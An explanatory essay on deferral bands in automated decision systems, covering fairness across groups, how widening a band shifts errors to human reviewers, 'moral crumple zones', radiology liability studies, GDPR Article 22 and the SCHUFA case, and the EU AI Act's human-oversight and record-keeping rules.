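Deferral can improve average accuracy while leaving one group further behind. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays or text by deferring the least confident predictions first. In one language task, deferring half of all cases raised accuracy on the rest from 77% to 95% in the second-worst-performing group, but only from 65% to 75% in the worst-performing group. In a task that involved identifying hair colour in photographs of faces, accuracy in the worst-performing group fell as the model deferred more cases.

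Deferring unsure cases can lower a model's accuracy on the rest if the model makes many confident errors. For example, a model that looks for fluid around the lungs can learn to rely on chest tubes, which doctors use to treat the condition. It may then confidently miss the fluid in patients without a tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed. Suppose the model decides 100 such cases. It is confident on 60 and gets 30 of them right, and it is unsure on 40 and gets 25 of them right. Its accuracy is 55% if it decides all 100 cases, but 50% if it defers the 40 unsure ones.

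Jones and colleagues found that deferral worked much better when accuracy was already similar across groups. When they trained models to reduce error in the worst-performing group, deferral improved accuracy in every group. This method requires knowing which group each training case belongs to. The groups in the study combined the correct answer with another feature, such as fluid without a tube, so the results don't directly show how deferral affects ethnic or income groups in a deployed system.

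Checking this takes a lot of data. In the NHS study, Kelly and colleagues found no systematic differences between demographic groups, but there were only 21 cancers among women of mixed ethnicity. They estimate that a reliable comparison needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per group. At the study's detection rate of 8 per 1,000, that would take 19,000 to 25,000 exams, more than the 10,000 to 15,000 they suggest.

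Groups can also differ in how often the system defers them. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that track what students know, with a cutoff that deferred 20% of cases overall. The rate was 19–22% for each gender, but it was 15–18% for younger students and 22–29% for older ones. The paper does not treat this age gap as unfair, because predictions for the older students were harder, and notes that equal rates would require separate cutoffs. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that most methods check only broad groups and can miss differences within them. Its method withholds a prediction only when the data contain enough evidence against both possible answers, so a small subgroup isn't deferred just for being small.

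In lending, being deferred can itself be a disadvantage. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, consider a system that hides uncertain predictions from loan officers. Applicants from groups with little credit data would go through slower, less consistent manual review more often than equally creditworthy applicants from other groups. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010, even though the same cutoff applies to everyone. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) also warns that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to defer people it would rather not serve.

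Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show every prediction, with a warning on the uncertain ones, but accept that this might not improve decisions. The experiment in which clinicians did worse after seeing misleading scores is a reason for caution. Giving each group its own cutoff raises a more direct legal problem, because the lender would have to use race or sex to decide how to treat an applicant, which US and UK law generally forbid. A lender could instead base the cutoff on how much credit history an applicant has, but that may still disadvantage some groups.

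Sometimes it is enough to change the cutoff for all applicants. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants each have a default rate of 5%. In the group with long credit histories, 800 people have a 2% chance of default and 200 have a 17% chance. The other group has little credit history, so the model assigns everyone a 5% chance. With the earlier band of 4.4% to 9.4%, underwriters review nobody in the first group and everybody in the second, where they turn away 190 people who would have repaid. If the lender raised the lower cutoff to 5.5% for all applicants, it would approve the whole second group automatically. Its expected profit on that group would fall from 98 to 85 per applicant, and it would lend to those 190 people and to 25 more who would default.

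## How the choice of band moves responsibility

Widening the deferral band can change who makes the errors far more than it changes the number of errors. In the 10,000-case table, suppose reviewers recognise 90% of positive cases and correctly clear 95% of negative ones. With a band of 1,500 cases (those scored 0.20 and 0.50), the system makes 224 errors and reviewers make about 98. Widening the band to 3,800 cases, by adding those scored 0.05 and 0.80, cuts the system's errors to 64 and raises the reviewers' to about 230.

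| Band | System's errors | Reviewers' errors | Total | System's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 cases | 224 | 98 | 322 | 70% |
| 3,800 cases | 64 | 230 | 294 | 22% |
| 3,800 cases, but reviewers always approve the system's best guess | 64 | 610 | 674 | 9% |

On the 2,300 cases that move to reviewers, the system would have made 160 errors. Reviewers avoid 147 of these but make 119 new ones. They wrongly act against 95 negatives that the system would have cleared and miss 24 positives that it would have caught. If longer hours raised reviewers' error rate across the wider band from 6.0% to 6.8%, the total number of errors would be no lower than with the narrow band, and reviewers would make 80% of them.

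The last row shows a nominal band, where reviewers have so little time or authority that they approve whichever outcome the system rates as more likely. It produces the same 674 errors as full automation, but a person has signed off on 610 of them. Anyone who knew only the cutoffs couldn't tell this band from the one in the row above.

A wide band also makes the vendor's classifier look better. Increasing reviews from 1,500 to 3,800 lowers the error rate among automatic decisions from 2.6% to 1.0%, although the classifier is the same and the deploying organisation pays for the extra reviews. If a contract made the vendor pay only for automatic errors, the vendor would have a reason to recommend deferring nearly everything. A contract that paid the vendor for each case automated would instead encourage it to recommend a narrow band. Tying payment to the joint risk, which includes the reviewers'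 errors, would avoid the first problem, but the vendor's payment would then depend partly on people it doesn't manage.

### Who could have prevented an error

The person who causes an error may not be the one who has to answer for it, or the one who could most easily have prevented it. In the wider band, for example, reviewers miss 24 positives scored 0.80. A reviewer caused each miss and may have to explain it to an employer or a court, but any reviewers of this accuracy would miss about 24 of the 240 positives at that score. The manager who set the upper cutoff at 0.90 could have prevented all 24 misses by lowering it to 0.75, though this would have caused 57 more wrongful actions. The manager therefore controls roughly how many errors of each kind there will be, even though reviewers control individual cases.

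Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who work closest to an automated system often take the blame for failures they could barely control. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology's reputation by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor without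 human failures. The commission also found systemic problems and recommended better control-room design.

Reviewers can be blamed for mistakes that became more likely because of how someone else set the cutoffs, the number of cases per hour and the information on the screen. If a platform sends more posts to review by lowering its lower cutoff but doesn't hire more moderators, each moderator will have less time per post and will probably make more mistakes. The log will record which moderator made each mistake but not the cutoff.

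Elish's argument, however, rests on a few well-known accidents, which can show how blame falls on operators but not how often it does so unfairly. Reviewers also differ from the operators at Three Mile Island, who were trying to understand a failure in progress. A reviewer receives a whole case and knows that the decision is theirs. A radiologist who has enough time, the patient's history and the freedom to disagree with the software has real control and can fairly be held responsible for a careless miss. Excusing every reviewer would also remove one reason to read carefully.

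An organisation can check whether its reviewers have this kind of control by measuring how long they spend on each deferred case and how often they disagree with the system's best guess. Reviewers as accurate as those in the example would disagree with it on about 20% of the 3,800 cases. A rate near zero suggests that the band is nominal. A high rate doesn't prove that the reviews are good, since careless reviewers disagree too.

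### Missed findings before mock jurors

In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents thought the radiologist would carry the legal responsibility for harm from an AI system, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. According to *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, a radiologist is liable only if there is harm to a patient, a clear causal link to the radiologist's work, and fault. Careful radiologists also miss cancers, so a miss is not automatically a fault. A court has to decide whether the radiologist should have seen the cancer, and an AI result can influence that judgment.

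In an experiment published in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge hypothetical malpractice cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants saw radiologists as more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it. Bernstein warned that this could leave radiologists worse off than if they had no AI. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that participants were less likely to find the radiologist liable if the AI had also missed the abnormality, or if participants learned the AI's error rates.

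The effect of error rates matters for deferred cases because the score is often weak evidence. A lawyer could present a score of 0.20 as a warning that the radiologist ignored. Jurors who knew that four out of five such cases are negative might see it differently. The experiment didn't test a system that abstains, so it can't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who received a case because the score was inconclusive.

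In a follow-up study, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% found the radiologist at fault after one reading of the scan with the AI's result available, and 53% did when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. The miss and the injury were the same in both versions, so a hospital can change how much its radiologists are blamed by changing the workflow, even if the second reading finds no more bleeds. AJMC (2026) notes that the study can't predict real verdicts, and that nobody knows whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

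These were lay Americans. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, point out that in some countries liability is determined by court-appointed experts, who may judge a disagreement with software differently.

If jurors punish radiologists for overruling an AI that turns out to be right, radiologists have a reason to agree with it. The fear of a lawsuit can also change how they read images. Suppose this fear makes a miss feel twice as bad to the earlier reviewer, who adjusts perfectly to the 1,800 deferred cases between 0.10 and 0.90. Misses fall from 77 to about 40, but false alarms rise from 242 to about 369. With misses and false alarms weighted as before, the total harm from errors rises by about 8%. Liability can therefore make human review of the band more nominal, because radiologists go along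 with the AI, or it can lead them to order more defensive recalls.

### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A lender might hope to avoid this rule by having an employee approve each result.

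The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, makes that harder. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. A woman identified as OQ could not get a loan after SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

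The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision. It held that "decision" is broad enough to cover a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated it automatically. The CJEU also concluded that the score affected OQ significantly, because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. A score is therefore a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, people would lack protection, because the agency could withhold the logic of the score on the grounds that it had made no decision, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't know the logic.

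The judgment moves some responsibility from the lender back to the company that built the score. A band that exists only in name gives no protection, because what counts is how lenders use the score in practice. The score became a decision because of a factual finding about the banks' behaviour (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong. In the US mortgage data described earlier, lenders approved about 40% of the applications that the automated systems had not accepted, so it would be hard to say that they refused in almost all cases. An approval rate of 2% would fit that description much better. The same score could also become a decision over time if reviewers gradually stopped disagreeing with it.

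Article 22 doesn't require a wide band, however, because it allows automatic decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An organisation relying on the contract or consent exception must let people obtain human intervention, give their views and contest the decision. Suppose a lender automatically declines 3,000 applicants under one of those two exceptions, and a tenth of them ask for a person. The lender reviews 300 cases instead of the 3,000 it would review if it deferred them all, but only applicants who know they can ask benefit.

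The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, says the article is now a prohibition with limited exceptions and the proposal would weaken it. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a draft compromise among the member states, circulating in March 2026, appeared to drop the change.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now lets organisations make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people about them and offer a way to comment, contest the decision and reach a person. A UK lender can therefore run a narrow band more easily than an EU one. The rules remain stricter for sensitive data such as health records, so a hospital has less freedom to narrow its band. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider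 how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. A reviewer who approves everything wouldn't help the lender or the hospital, because their decisions would still count as solely automated.

In the United States, lenders' duties hardly depend on whether a person or a machine decides. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns down an applicant to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, covers applicants whose scores fall in a "gray band" and go to an underwriter. If the underwriter declines the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and the underwriter's assessment. An automatic decline needs reasons only from the score. Lenders therefore have a small reason to keep the band narrow, since every declined referral takes more explaining, and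 no reason to add a nominal reviewer.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Most content moderation falls outside that category and comes under the Digital Services Act instead.

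These duties don't apply yet. EU governments gave final approval in June 2026 to amendments that delayed them, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments also let the Commission limit the Act's requirements where another law, such as the one on medical devices, has similar rules for AI.

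The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

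Neither article requires a person to decide every case, or any particular share of cases. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, a narrow band could be lawful if someone can watch the automatic decisions and stop them. Vara takes this view of its mammogram software. It presents the monitor that returns a site to full human reading as its way of meeting the Act's oversight requirement, and compares this to an autopilot that hands control back to the pilots.

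Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) explains that under US aviation rules, pilots remain legally responsible even while software is flying the plane. If screening followed that model, radiologists would be responsible for exams that the software had cleared and they had never opened. They couldn't have prevented a miss in those exams, so a fairer rule would hold the vendor responsible for the software and the programme responsible for deciding to use it and for checking samples of its work.

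The Act works against a nominal band, but perhaps not very effectively. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act divides responsibility for over-reliance unevenly and focuses too much on providers, when the system's design and the setting in which people use it both contribute. A vendor can include a warning and a training module, but the hospital or lender decides how many cases a reviewer gets each morning. Even a reviewer who understands over-reliance can't assess a loan application properly in 30 seconds. Regulators could read the duty to support overseers as covering workload.

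The new dates create another gap. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that stand-alone systems on the market before 2 December 2027 come under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, except that systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender could therefore keep an old scorecard outside the rules for years. Changing a cutoff within a range the provider had planned for probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification, but an organisation that is unsure might keep its cutoffs even after drift has made them wrong.

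### Liability for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects, even if the injured person cannot prove carelessness. It covers injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses. A woman might have a claim if an AI system missed her cancer, but an applicant refused a loan or a user whose post was removed would not.

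A vendor might still prefer a wide band, because it could say that the product only advised a radiologist, who made the decision. The directive weakens that argument. If a defect and someone else's mistake together cause an injury, the manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the other party. The vendor can still argue that the product wasn't defective because its instructions left such cases to a radiologist, so a nominal band remains of some use to it.

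Control of the cutoff can also affect who is legally liable. A manufacturer can be liable for defects that appear after the sale if they come from software updates or other changes under its control, so a vendor that adjusts each site's cutoffs remotely is probably responsible for those adjustments. A hospital that moved a cutoff far beyond what the vendor had planned for could count as a manufacturer if the change was substantial. This gives hospitals a reason to keep the vendor's default, even though local calibration is often safer.

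Claims against the hospital or the radiologist still fall mostly under national law and usually require fault. The Commission proposed a second directive to make such claims easier when AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025. An injured patient may therefore find it easier to sue when defective software clears an exam by itself than when a tired radiologist misreads one because the hospital set the band too wide.

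### Recording who chose the cutoff

Most of these rules assume that someone can find out afterwards how a decision was made. For a deferral system, that requires a record of the cutoffs, the reasons for them, who approved them, and who may change them.

Parts of such a record are already compulsory or will be. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document, including their main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, any planned changes, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. A vendor's default cutoff should appear there. If a hospital or lender later picks its own cutoff, the provider's file won't include the reasons. Deployers must keep the system's logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be far too short in breast screening,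 where missed cancers can take years to appear.

Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals keep a searchable inventory of all clinical AI tools, showing who is accountable for each. They also recommend considering a new review whenever a tool or its risk plan changes, and reassigning responsibility when people leave. At Duke Health, a US hospital system, each tool has a clinical owner and a model owner, who both help investigate any safety event that may involve it. The same arrangement could cover cutoffs. For the wider band in the example, a useful entry would include the errors the organisation expects in every 10,000 cases, about 64 automatic and 230 by reviewers. It would also record that the organisation chose this band over one of 1,500 that was cheaper overall but missed 66 more positives.

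Organisations often lack anything like this. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an opinion article about smaller companies, says that few have a written, approved decision on whether a system is high-risk, and that teams tend to point to an organisational chart when asked about human oversight. Such a chart shows who supervises the underwriters, but not who decided that applicants with a 5% chance of default should go to them.

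One objection is that records create evidence for lawsuits. A hospital might not want a jury to read that it had expected to miss 139 positive cases. Joyce and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider legal protection for organisations that share information about AI safety problems, which could reduce this fear. Openness may also help a defendant, since people in the mock-juror experiments blamed the radiologist less when they knew how often the AI was wrong. It is unclear whether a jury would be as forgiving of an error rate the hospital had chosen itself.

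A named owner could become another crumple zone. If the finance department pays for 1,500 reviews and an analyst then sets the cutoffs to fit that number, naming only the analyst in the record would blame someone who had little choice. The record should say which limit determined the cutoffs and who set it.

The organisation should also decide carefully who can change a cutoff. If anyone on the operations team can move it, one person trying to clear an afternoon's backlog can alter how the organisation treats thousands of people. If every change needs a committee's approval, a faulty cutoff may stay in use for weeks after a software upgrade. A reasonable compromise is to let a duty manager widen the band or stop automatic decisions immediately, but to require approval from someone outside the operations team before anyone narrows the band. Widening still needs a prompt check, because it adds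 to the reviewers' work and errors.

When an algorithm adjusts the cutoffs as the queue changes, people can approve only the rule it follows and the limits on that rule. The log therefore has to store the score, the model version and both cutoffs for every decision.
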